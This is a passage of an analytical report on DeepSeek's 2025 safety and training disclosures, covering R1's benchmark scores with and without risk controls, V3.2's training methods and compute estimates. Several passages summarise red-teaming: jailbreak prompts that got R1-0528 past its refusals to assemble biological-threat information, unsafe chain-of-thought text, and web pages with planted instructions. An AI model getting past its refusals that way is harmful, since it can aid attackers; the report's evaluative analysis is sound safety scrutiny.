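| BBQ | Social bias | 96.6 | No separate score |
| Anthropic Red Team | Messages written to provoke harmful answers | 96.2 | No separate score |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 95.3 | No separate score |
| Do-Not-Answer | Requests a model should decline, across 61 types of risk | 94.8 | No separate score |
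| HarmBench | Harmful requests, including requests for copyrighted text | 89.3 | 35.0 |
| **Average** | | **95.0** | **85.9** |

With risk controls, R1 averaged slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6) and slightly lower than Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B (95.3). DeepSeek concluded that R1 was about as safe as other leading models. Without the controls, R1 had the lowest average in the comparison.

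The difference between R1's two averages comes entirely from HarmBench, where its score falls by 54.3 points without the risk controls. Averaged over six tests, that is a drop of about 9 points. For the other five tests, DeepSeek reported one score, used it in both averages, and did not explain whether the controls were on. If they were on, R1 might well have scored lower without them, and the 85.9 average for R1 without controls would be too high. If they were off, DeepSeek had no measurement of what the controls add on those tests. The two HarmBench scores are therefore much more informative than the two averages.

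A score of 35.0 means the bare model responded safely to only about a third of HarmBench's requests. DeepSeek attributed the poor result to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 did not refuse when asked for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Reproducing song lyrics is much less worrying than explaining how to commit a violent crime, but DeepSeek did not break the score down by subject to show how many failures were of each kind. It also replaced HarmBench's usual automated judge, which it found unreliable, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so its scores are not directly comparable with HarmBench results published elsewhere.

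Some of R1's unsafe text was apparently in its reasoning and not in its final answers. DeepSeek gave a second set of R1 scores labeled "hide cot" ("cot" is short for "chain of thought"), which seems to mean that the judge saw only the final answer. The bare model scored 58.0 on HarmBench in this set, compared with 35.0 in the first. People who run a downloaded copy can read all the reasoning, so the lower score applies to what they would see.

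V3 scored 67.0 on HarmBench without risk controls, well above R1 on either measure. The models share a base and differ only in post-training, so the gap is direct evidence against the argument that DeepSeek's 2025 updates needed no new safety tests because their architecture had not changed.

The scores without risk controls apply to people who download R1. The keyword list and V3's review run on DeepSeek's servers and are not part of the weights, so a downloaded copy has only the safety behavior that R1 learned in training. Scientific American reported that users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by the day the *Nature* paper came out. DeepSeek wrote that open models face more severe security challenges because copies that people run themselves lack a risk control system. A business building a product on R1 can follow the company's advice to add one, but someone who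 wants harmful answers has no reason to do so.

R1's scores with its filter are still useful for comparing services. DeepSeek treated other companies' results as the combined effect of the model and any filters around it, so these scores are the fairest match for them. But the table has no filter-free scores for closed models such as Claude and o1, so it cannot show whether R1's own safety training was weaker than theirs or whether those models also depend heavily on filters.

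### DeepSeek's own test set

The public tests differ in their categories, languages and scoring methods, so DeepSeek also built its own test set, which has 28 subcategories in four groups. For each subcategory, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o sorted each answer into one of three classes. A "safe" answer is relevant, recognizes the ethical risk in the question and warns the user about it. An "unsafe" answer breaks the safety standards. A "rejection" is a bare refusal, which DeepSeek ranked between the other two because it gives the user no information about the risk. On a sample of answers, GPT-4o's labels matched human judgments more than 95% of the time.

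| Group | Subcategories | Unsafe answers without risk controls | Unsafe answers with risk controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and prejudice | 8 | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| Illegal and criminal behavior | 11 | 28.9% | 6.6% |
| Harmful behavior | 5 | 32.5% | 13.0% |
| Moral and ethical issues | 4 | 16.9% | 6.9% |
| **All questions** | **28** | **25.2%** | **8.5%** |

Without risk controls, R1 gave unsafe answers to about 280 of the 1,120 questions, and the controls cut that to about 95. Its unsafe rate without controls was the highest of any model DeepSeek tested, above GPT-4o (22.0%) and V3 without controls (17.6%). With controls, its rate was slightly lower than those of o1 (9.0%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.7%).

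Unsafe answers fell by 16.7 points, but the rejection rate rose by 21.7 points, from 5.6% to 27.3%. The share of safe answers therefore fell by 5 points, which suggests that the controls also blocked some acceptable answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 3.6% of the questions, and DeepSeek said it balanced safety and usefulness well.

DeepSeek's written conclusions are sometimes more accurate for its service, which has risk controls, than for the model alone. It wrote that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behavior. With risk controls, that group has the lowest unsafe rate of the four question groups. Without them, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the group's questions, its second-worst result. That rate also makes it less likely that song lyrics explain most of R1's failures on HarmBench, because the illegal group covers subjects such as violence, terrorism, drugs and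 cybercrime, and DeepSeek put intellectual property in a different group, harmful behavior.

To see whether R1 was less safe in other languages, DeepSeek translated the questions into 50 of them. It translated the full set for widely used languages and a sample for less common ones, for a total of 9,330 questions. Each safe answer earned 5 points, each rejection 4 and each unsafe answer none. The score is the percentage of possible points earned.

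| Model | Without risk controls | With risk controls |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | No separate score | 75.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No separate score | 88.3 |

The Chinese and English results, converted to the same scale, come to about 74 for R1 without controls and 86 with them, almost the same as the averages across 50 languages. Without controls, R1's scores ranged from 66.8 in Vietnamese to 84.1 in Urdu. DeepSeek classed a language as high-risk for a model if the model scored below 60 in it, and found no such language for R1, one for V3 without controls, and two for GPT-4o. These results support DeepSeek's conclusion that R1 had no obvious weak language, but a bare refusal earns four fifths of the points, so a model can score well by refusing often.

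DeepSeek also tested R1 against deliberate attempts to get around its safety training. It found that these attempts made the model much less safe when it ran without the risk control system, and that the system prevented most of the damage.

### Gaps in the R1 safety report

Nearly all of these tests examine what R1 writes when asked a harmful or sensitive question. They do not measure how much real help it could give a capable attacker. For example, the 40 questions on cybercrime, one of the 28 subcategories, can show that a model gives objectionable advice, but not whether it could find and exploit a weakness in a real system. No subcategory is devoted to biological or chemical weapons, and none of the tests covers self-replication or loss of human control. The paper therefore omits the frontier-risk tests reported the day before, and it remains unknown whether DeepSeek ever ran them on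 R1. DeepSeek later commissioned an outside assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), of a much newer model.

The emphasis on content partly reflects a national pattern. *AI Safety in China #24* summarizes a report by CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, which found that foreign safety tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. DeepSeek took a mixed approach, using established international benchmarks alongside its own categories, which include "Cults and Superstition" and "Threats to National Security", and a review prompt that requires compliance with local policies.

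The report's safety results also do not cover agents or the added risks of tool use, because DeepSeek tested R1 as a chatbot without tools. The report gives no safety results for the six smaller models released with R1, which did not go through R1's harmlessness training.

An AI governance researcher criticized the R1 paper in a review for the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and in a blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. In the post, the researcher praises the model's technical achievements and calls the safety evaluation "very thorough", but objects that all of it is static. DeepSeek tested robustness with a large collection of hostile prompts prepared in advance, whereas a real attacker can try something new after each refusal. The researcher also objects that the paper does not discuss who is responsible when R1 produces harmful content. This objection is fair, because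 DeepSeek advised other companies to add risk controls but did not address who should answer for a copy that has none.

The same critic considers the data disclosure inadequate. The supplement states how many mathematics and programming problems DeepSeek used, but not exactly where they came from, how the company collected them, or whether they raise bias or copyright problems. The review recommends standard dataset documentation and independent audits. An audit would also address the weakness in the exchange about OpenAI, where referees had to judge DeepSeek's answer without seeing the data.

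DeepSeek published the safety results late, almost eight months after it released R1, when R1-0528 and V3.1 were already in service. The safety report has no results for either newer model, although the US standards agency NIST soon published its own evaluation of all three models. DeepSeek recorded the HELM scores in April, so it had some of its evidence on R1 about a month before it released R1-0528, whose model card contained no safety results.

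DeepSeek wrote that it had built its in-house test set "to monitor the overall safety level of the model", and it had run the questions on both V3 and R1. It may also have run them privately on later models, but it published no results from the test set when it released V3.1-Terminus five days after the *Nature* paper.

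## The short V3.2-Exp report and the fuller V3.2 report (September to December 2025)

On September 29, 2025, one week after V3.1-Terminus, DeepSeek released an experimental model called V3.2-Exp. Unlike the four updates before it, it had its own technical report. *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* is six pages long, mostly describes a single change to the architecture, and contains no safety test. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the report released with V3.2 on December 1, is more than 20 pages long and covers training in far more detail, but it doesn't contain a safety test either.

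| | V3.2-Exp report | V3.2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 pages | More than 20 pages |
| Main sections | Architecture, training, evaluations | Introduction, architecture, post-training, evaluation, conclusion with limitations |
| Architecture and method | Sparse attention in full; post-training in two paragraphs | The same, plus formulas for reinforcement learning and an account of agent training |
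| Training data | Token counts for the added training; no sources | Also the number and origin of agent tasks; still no sources for pre-training |
| Compute | Cost of running the model, not of training it | Also the post-training budget as a share of pre-training cost; no total |
| Capability results | 14 tests, against V3.1-Terminus | 19 scores, against five other companies' models, plus four contests |
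| Safety tests or risk assessment | None | None |

### Sparse attention in V3.2-Exp

A conventional language model compares each token with every earlier token, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2-Exp adds a small component, the "lightning indexer", that scores all the earlier tokens for relevance using little computation. The main calculation then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, less than 2% of a text at the model's limit of about 128,000 tokens.

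DeepSeek added the indexer to the base version of V3.1-Terminus through further training. It first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to predict which tokens the full calculation weighted most heavily. It then trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps with token selection switched on. The report gives the learning rate and token count for each phase.

To isolate the effect of the new mechanism, DeepSeek kept the post-training pipeline, algorithm and data it had used for Terminus. V3.2-Exp scored higher than Terminus on seven of the 14 tests, lower on six and the same on one. The largest drop in percentage points was on the mathematics test HMMT 2025, from 86.1% to 83.6%. DeepSeek attributed this drop and two others to shorter reasoning, and wrote that the gap closed in intermediate versions of the model that reasoned for as long as Terminus. It did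 not report the scores of those versions.

None of the 14 tests specifically measures performance on long documents, although long inputs were the reason for the change. Outsiders ran such tests after the release, and DeepSeek cited them in December. On one, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than Terminus. DeepSeek had ended the September report by announcing more testing "in real-world scenarios" to find the weaknesses of sparse attention. It had also immediately moved its app and paid API to the new model and cut API prices by more than half, as TechNode (2025) reported.

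On November 17, seven weeks after the release, DeepSeek added a correction to the model card explaining that its sample code for running V3.2-Exp had handled token positions wrongly in the indexer, which could make the model perform worse. DeepSeek also replaced the code.

The September report is therefore also the first account of how DeepSeek trained Terminus. It has one paragraph on the specialist models and one on the single round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek contrasted that round with the several rounds that "previous DeepSeek models" had gone through. The change must have come with Terminus or earlier, but DeepSeek did not say when.

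DeepSeek published nothing on whether sparse attention affected refusals. It could have used the same comparison to check, by running both models through its in-house safety questions, because they differed in one known respect. Sparse attention could plausibly affect refusals, since a model that uses only part of a long conversation might miss a rule that a service's operator placed near the beginning.

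### What the V3.2 report adds

V3.2 has the same architecture as V3.2-Exp, so most of the new material in the December report concerns post-training. The report repeats September's two paragraphs on specialists and merged reinforcement learning almost unchanged. The specialists covered six fields: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, coding agents, search agents and general agent tasks, the last of which was new. A model trained on the specialists' answers was slightly weaker than they were, and the final round of reinforcement learning closed the gap. DeepSeek merged the rounds of reinforcement learning because a model trained in successive stages tends to lose earlier skills as it learns new ones.

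The report then explains how DeepSeek kept this training stable over thousands of steps. The algorithm is still Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method DeepSeek used for R1, but the calculation of each answer's advantage is simpler:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards

For R1, DeepSeek had also divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It did not comment on dropping this step. In the earlier example of sixteen answers, four of them correct, each correct answer now has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, instead of about 1.7 and −0.6.

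Several of the stabilizing techniques deal with a mismatch between the model that writes the answers and the model that learns from them. To save time, DeepSeek generates a large batch of answers and then updates the weights several times on that batch. By the later updates, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. DeepSeek therefore assigns each answer a mask, *M*, by this rule:

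*M* = 0 if *A* < 0 and (1/|*o*|) Σₜ log(π_old(*o*ₜ) / π_θ(*o*ₜ)) > δ; otherwise *M* = 1

Here *o* is an answer of |*o*| tokens, π_old is the probability that the older model gave each token when it wrote the answer, and π_θ is the probability the current model gives it. When *M* is 0, the training program ignores the answer's reward. This happens only if the answer scored below the group's average and the current model has become much less likely to write it. DeepSeek reasoned that a model learns a lot from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would now rarely make can disrupt training.

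A second technique corrects the penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model. The usual estimate of that drift assumes that the current model wrote the answers, so DeepSeek multiplies it by π_θ/π_old to remove the resulting error. Without this correction, the estimate can give enormous weight to tokens that the current model has almost stopped using. The third technique, Keep Routing, is the method DeepSeek had been using since V3-0324 without disclosing it. The fourth makes the update use the same shortlist of likely tokens that the model picked from when it wrote the answers.

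Another developer could implement all of this from the report, but would have to find δ and the strength of the drift penalty by experiment because DeepSeek did not publish them. DeepSeek did note that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can work better.

The most unusual disclosure is a table of the tasks DeepSeek used to train the model as an agent. In the table, "real" environments are ones that use actual search services and programming tools.

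| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | 50,275 | Real | Synthesized |
| Code agent | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from the internet |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from the internet |
| General agent | 4,417 | Synthesized | Synthesized |
| Total | 85,267 | | |

For the coding tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports from GitHub, each paired with the change that fixed the bug. An agent then installed the software and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept a case only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail. For the search tasks, one agent researched an obscure subject and wrote a question and answer about it. Several other agents then tried to answer the question, and a checking agent kept it only if the original answer was right and all the attempts were wrong.

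The general tasks came from an agent that built small artificial environments. It filled a database, wrote tools for using it, and set a problem and a program to check solutions. It then made the problem harder in steps. One example asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. DeepSeek kept the tasks that V3.2 could solve at least once in a hundred attempts, which left 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50 tasks, V3.2-Exp solved 12% on the first attempt and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%. Training on the general tasks alone raised scores on three tool-use benchmarks that DeepSeek had not used in training, while training on search and code alone did not.

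DeepSeek also reported capability scores more carefully than in the V3.1 card. V3.2 scored 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified with the company's internal framework, and DeepSeek reported that other setups, including two used by outside developers, gave results between 72% and 74%. It disclosed that V3.2 often rechecks its own work until it reaches its context limit, which lowers its scores on some tool-use tests. It also reported two scores on the web-search test BrowseComp, 67.6% with a technique that clears old material from the model's input and 51.4% without it.

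Few developers publish this much about post-training. The report is DeepSeek's best answer in 2025 to the second of the five questions, on data, though it covers only the agent tasks. It omits the sources of the pre-training text and the number of examples the specialists produced.

### Safety in the V3.2 documents

The phrase "human alignment" in the V3.2 report may refer to safety training. DeepSeek wrote that the final round of reinforcement learning combined human alignment with reasoning and agent work, but did not define the term. It could mean refusing dangerous requests, matching users' tastes in tone and length, or both. DeepSeek had rewarded harmlessness as well as helpfulness in the last stage of R1's training, so it probably still did so in some form. It wrote that the human alignment data came from specialist models, but safety is not among the six specialist fields. The data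 may have come from the models it trained for writing and general questions. DeepSeek also mentioned its "existing helpful RL datasets", but none for harmlessness.

For general requests, another model scored each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria) written for that prompt. The report includes no rubrics, so readers cannot tell whether refusing a question about explosives scored higher than answering it fully. It also does not specify whether DeepSeek still judged both the reasoning and the answer for harmlessness, as it had with R1.

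DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 50,275 agent tasks with live web search. Its descriptions of the four kinds of agent task include none in which a web page contains planted instructions or the right response is to decline. DeepSeek may have trained on such tasks without describing them.

The V3.2 report has no safety evaluation and does not discuss misuse. It mentions refusals only once, in an appendix on programming contests. When choosing which of the model's attempts to submit, DeepSeek discarded those in which the model said it could not or would not solve the problem. The limitations section lists three shortcomings: V3.2 knows less about the world than the leading closed models, needs more tokens to reach the same quality, and does worse on complex tasks. DeepSeek divided the contributors into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. None of these groups is specifically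 for safety, though people in any of them could have worked on it.

The shorter documents add nothing on the subject. A user's copy of the model card, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, claims improved "compliance", but in context this means following instructions in agent tasks. The card's plainest warning is that the sample code for reading the model's output is unsuitable for production "without robust error handling". The news note, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, covers performance, tool use and access. None of the documents explains why DeepSeek considered the weights safe to release, or says whether anyone at the company had to decide that. DeepSeek published further technical documentation for V3.2 in April 2026, more than four months after releasing the weights.

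### V3.2-Speciale

DeepSeek released a second model, V3.2-Speciale, on December 1 to test how far longer reasoning could improve its results. The model earned 35 of 42 points on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and solved 10 of 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest. It used an average of 77,000 tokens on problems from the contest site Codeforces, compared with 42,000 for V3.2.

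DeepSeek described Speciale's training in three sentences of the V3.2 report. It trained the model "exclusively on reasoning data", penalized long answers less, and added data and a reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, its model for mathematical proofs. DeepSeek had trained V3.2 on agent and human alignment data as well. If V3.2's training to refuse harmful requests was in the human alignment data, Speciale did not receive it.

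How Speciale responds to such requests depends partly on which model its training started from, which DeepSeek did not disclose. If it started from the base model, it had little chance to learn refusals except from pre-training text, which may include conversations written by other AI systems. If it started from a version that had already learned to refuse, some of that behavior may have survived. DeepSeek also did not define "reasoning data", so the reasoning examples could have contained refusals too. DeepSeek reported no refusal rate for Speciale, but research on other models suggests that it would refuse less often than V3.2. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models that had no safety training in their reasoning were less safe than the models they came from.

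In its news note, DeepSeek called Speciale "API-only for now", although the model's weights were already public. Software developer Simon Willison's post *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists both V3.2 and Speciale as open-weight releases of December 1 under the MIT License. "API-only" apparently meant that Speciale was not in DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek offered API access for "community evaluation & research" through a temporary connection that would close on December 15 and did not support tool calls. The company could end this trial, but the downloadable version had no end date and no monitoring. The lack of tool calls limits what Speciale can do unaided, but users can train a downloaded copy further.

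### The safety content of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b four months before V3.2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how the models respond to forbidden requests and to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It also reports that both models were worse than OpenAI's o4-mini at following a service operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. The card warns developers not to show users the models' raw reasoning without filtering it, because it may contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies. DeepSeek's own tests of R1 had pointed to a similar problem, but the V3.2 documents contain no such warning.

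OpenAI also tested what an attacker could do with the weights. It trained a private copy of gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests, then trained it further on biology and on hacking exercises. An internal advisory group concluded that even this copy fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability in both areas. Three outside reviewers examined the method and made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted 11. One reviewer, the AI evaluation organization METR (2025), said it had reviewed the method for two risk areas and had not assessed the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

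The gpt-oss card gives much less detail on training methods than the V3.2 report does. OpenAI wrote that it had used techniques similar to those for its o3 model, but gave no formulas or task counts. It described the pre-training data as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It did disclose that it used a filter for hazardous biological knowledge and that training the larger model took 2.1 million GPU hours.

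Few companies could repeat OpenAI's attack simulation, but much less demanding tests exist. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model from the same month as V3.2, includes results from 72 safety datasets, with safe responses above 95% in most categories. These tests measure whether a model refuses, not how much damage it could help with. DeepSeek had already run such tests on V3 and R1, so the effort of building them cannot explain why the V3.2 report has none.

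### Criticism in December 2025 and the replies

Critics noticed the omission within days. In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the model's price and mathematics but objected that the paper contained no safety information about a release that DeepSeek could not reverse. He had looked for even one sentence saying that the company had tested the model's safety or saw no need to, and found none. He called this "deeply irresponsible and completely unacceptable". He also quoted a short comic scene by David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk. In it, Manheim asks whether the model had any safety testing and gets the baffled reply that it is a good model. He then checks the model card and finds "absolutely no mention of misuse or safety".

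Shakeel Hashim was more cautious in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. He wrote that DeepSeek did not appear to have tested V3.2 before releasing it, which would be extremely irresponsible if true. He also worried that silence from a leading Chinese developer makes it harder to argue that China takes AI safety seriously, and gives American companies an excuse to cut corners themselves.

Hashim himself raised the possibility that DeepSeek ran tests and kept the results private. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter went further, arguing that the Chinese state handles worries about powerful technology companies out of public view, so a company doing a lot of safety work would probably keep it secret. DeepSeek's September statement about safety assessments and press reports of private tests give this some support, though neither names V3.2. This is a good reason not to conclude that DeepSeek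 did no testing, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's complaint, which was about DeepSeek's silence. A business deciding whether to build on V3.2 cannot use results it cannot see, and a sentence confirming that tests had taken place would not have helped an attacker.

Open weights also let other people test a model, and DeepSeek invited them to when it offered Speciale for "community evaluation". This works to some extent. While preparing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran biological risk tests on R1-0528, for which DeepSeek had published no safety results. Using jailbreak prompts to get past refusals, OpenAI found that R1-0528 and the other models it tested seemed able to assemble relevant information on all five stages of creating a biological threat. That falls short of being able to make a weapon, but users of R1-0528 could reasonably want to know it. The finding was published on August 5, ten weeks after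 the weights came out, by a competitor with its own reasons for running the test.

The delay matters more for dangerous abilities than for ordinary faults. Outsiders tested V3.2-Exp on long documents after its release, and if it had done badly, users would have lost some accuracy until they switched to another model. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually withdrawn from its official page, but copies still circulate.

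The remaining reply is that V3.2 was too weak to be a serious danger. Another of Mowshowitz's readers wrote that current models posed only "mundane threats", such as helping hackers hack better, and that V3.2 was not going to take over the world. The critics largely accepted this. Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and Mowshowitz judged it to be behind the most advanced models. DeepSeek had written in the report that the gap between open and closed models was widening.

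They were probably right about V3.2 as a whole, but its abilities were uneven. DeepSeek claimed that V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5 and that Speciale surpassed GPT-5. On SWE-bench Verified, V3.2 came within two points of GPT-5. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* believed that Speciale was the first system capable of Olympiad gold that the public could use, since OpenAI and Google had not generally released theirs. General rankings don't measure whether a model that is strong in mathematics and code is also strong at finding weaknesses in software. Hashim answered that models will at some point become dangerous, and that a developer can learn this before releasing the weights only by testing each model.

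Saying that a model is behind the frontier is also a judgment about risk, which a developer can support with evidence. The larger gpt-oss model was weaker than OpenAI's o3 on most of the biological tests, but OpenAI still published a comparison with the open models already available, including R1-0528. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add much to the biological capabilities of open models. DeepSeek could have made a similar case for V3.2.

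## What can be worked out about training data and compute

DeepSeek last published a full breakdown of a model's training compute in December 2024, for V3. For its 2025 models it gave some token counts, one percentage and, for R1, a cost figure published eight months after the release. Outsiders can reconstruct much of the total compute from these numbers. DeepSeek's statements about training data are much less useful to them. These are scattered across several documents and mostly apply to a single model or stage of training. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using the output of Anthropic's Claude models as training data, a source that none of those documents mentions.

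### Compute from token counts

The usual approximation for the arithmetic in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per token for each active parameter, with inactive parameters left out. When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs the calculation backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations.

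V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so training takes about 222 billion operations per token. For 14.8 trillion tokens, pre-training compute comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

V3.1 and V3.2 have the same number of active parameters, so the same calculation applies. V3.1's training on long texts used 839 billion tokens, or about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For V3.2, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 15,000 steps of training with sparse attention, each on 480 texts of 128K (131,072) tokens. That comes to 943.7 billion tokens, or about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The warm-up before it used only 2.1 billion tokens, too few to change the rounded total. V3.2-Exp and V3.2 probably share this training, so its tokens should be counted only once. NVIDIA's page for the later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, lists the base version of V3.2-Exp as its starting point.

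By this method, V3.1 and V3.2 together added about 12% to the compute used for V3. This estimate is too low because the formula leaves out most of the extra computation that long texts require.

### The cost of long texts

Attention compares each token with earlier ones by multiplying intermediate values with each other, not with parameters, so a formula based on parameter count leaves out this computation.

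The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains the dimensions needed to estimate the missing part. V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each. For each earlier token, a head compares two lists of 192 numbers and then blends in a list of 128 numbers. In training, this gives:

attention per token ≈ 6 × 61 × 128 × (192 + 128) × earlier tokens ≈ 15 million × earlier tokens

On average, a token in a text of length *L* has *L*/2 tokens before it. DeepSeek packed several documents into each training text and let tokens attend across the boundaries between them, so *L* is the length of the whole training text, even when the documents in it were short.

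| Length of training text | Counted by the formula, per token | Attention, per token | Attention as a share of the formula's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens (ordinary pre-training) | 222 billion | 31 billion | 14% |
| 32K tokens | 222 billion | 246 billion | 111% |
| 128K tokens | 222 billion | 982 billion | 443% |

The correction is modest for V3's pre-training and large for V3.1:

| Stage | Tokens | Formula alone | With attention |
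|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V3 long-text training | 126 billion | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| V3.1 long-text training | 839 billion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| V3.2 sparse training | 943.7 billion | 2.1 × 10²³ | Somewhat higher |

V3.2 uses sparse attention, so it needs a smaller correction than V3.1, but it still needs one because its lightning indexer scores every earlier token. The stages that led to V3.2's base model total at least 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That minimum is less than half the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

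DeepSeek's GPU hours also show that training on long texts takes more compute per token. V3's long-text training took 119,000 GPU hours for 126 billion tokens, or about 946,000 hours per trillion, compared with 180,000 per trillion in ordinary pre-training. Each token therefore took more than five times as many GPU hours in the long-text stage. The corrected estimate of operations per token rises only by a factor of about 3.3, so the processors probably also worked less efficiently on long texts.

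V3.1's long-text training would have taken about 790,000 GPU hours at V3's average rate for that stage. V3.1 used a larger share of 32K texts than V3 did, and these take less compute, so adjusting for this lowers the estimate to about 620,000. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3, the stage would have cost between $1.2 million and $1.6 million, or roughly a quarter of V3's pre-training bill. DeepSeek may have made its software faster since V3, so the real figure could be lower. Even so, V3.1 was a much bigger investment than its short model card suggests. DeepSeek could have made these estimates unnecessary by publishing the stage's GPU hours.

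### The 10% claim

These estimates do not cover post-training. The compute for reinforcement learning depends on how many answers the model generates and how long they are. DeepSeek said that V3.2's final round ran for "thousands of steps", but did not disclose the number of questions per step, answers per question or tokens per answer.

In the introduction to the V3.2 report, DeepSeek described a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". It repeated the 10% figure in the discussion of results, but applied it to the budget for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning alone exceeded 10%, the total for post-training was higher, because it also includes fine-tuning on the specialist models' answers.

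DeepSeek did not say which pre-training cost it was comparing with. The most natural candidate is V3's 2.664 million GPU hours, which would put V3.2's post-training above 266,400 hours, or about $533,000. If the base also includes V3.1's long-text training, the minimum rises to about 330,000 to 345,000 hours. The least likely reading is that DeepSeek meant only V3.2's own sparse training, which took about 170,000 hours at V3's ordinary rate. A tenth of that is 17,000 hours, which would hardly have supported DeepSeek's argument that open models suffer from too little post-training.

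The *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists the cost of training R1 in its supplement as about $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour. This covers only what DeepSeek added to V3's base, which had already cost $5.3 million to pre-train, though press coverage often compares it with the cost of training entire models.

| Model | Post-training, in H800 hours | Share of V3's pre-training hours |
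|---|---|---|
| V3 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 147,000 | 5.5% |
| V3.2, if V3's pre-training is the base | More than 266,400 | More than 10% |

On that reading, post-training grew more than fiftyfold in a year. The trend is probably real even if the exact multiple is wrong, since DeepSeek wrote that it had seen "consistent performance improvements" as it extended the budget. It didn't publish a curve or table of those improvements, so another laboratory deciding how much to spend on reinforcement learning can tell that spending more helped, but not how much more DeepSeek spent or how many points it gained.

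The word "exceeding" also sets no upper limit, so a budget of either 11% or 60% would fit the claim.

### What the compute figures leave out

V3's 2.788 million GPU hours exclude earlier experiments, but DeepSeek's report gives enough detail to calculate a lower limit for part of the compute they used. To test two techniques, predicting an extra token and balancing the experts with a bias, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes with and without each technique, for a total of eight runs. The small models had 2.4 billion active parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The large ones had 20.9 billion and trained on 540 billion or 578 billion tokens. By the same formula, the eight runs used 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 11% of the compute for V3's pre-training. These are only the experiments shown in two tables, and the report mentions others.

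The lack of information about failed runs is a smaller gap for V3 than for its successors. DeepSeek wrote that V3's pre-training had no "irrecoverable loss spikes" and that the company never had to go back to an earlier version of the model. It made no such statement about V3.1 or V3.2.

The specialist models are probably a larger omission. DeepSeek wrote that each one received "large-scale" reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether the 10% includes that training. If it does not, V3.2's post-training could have used several times the published minimum compute.

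Generating the training tasks also takes compute. If V3.2 got a full hundred attempts at each of the 4,417 general agent tasks DeepSeek kept, just filtering for solvable tasks required 441,700 attempts, each a sequence of tool calls. DeepSeek did not disclose how many tasks it discarded.

DeepSeek did not name the hardware it used to train V3.1 or V3.2. It measured V3.2's running costs on H800 processors in its live service, but it may have trained the model on different hardware. Even a published number of GPU hours would be hard to convert into a number of operations without knowing the hardware.

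DeepSeek attributed V3.2's weaker world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" than leading closed models had, and planned to increase pre-training. It must have had an estimate of its own total to say so, but it left outsiders to reconstruct the figure. The reconstruction above suggests that DeepSeek's statement is fair.

### Statements about training data

DeepSeek's disclosures on data come from five documents published over twelve months. Most of them cover less than they first seem to.

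| Applies to | What DeepSeek disclosed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly English and Chinese, with more mathematics and code than V2 | V3 report, December 2024 |
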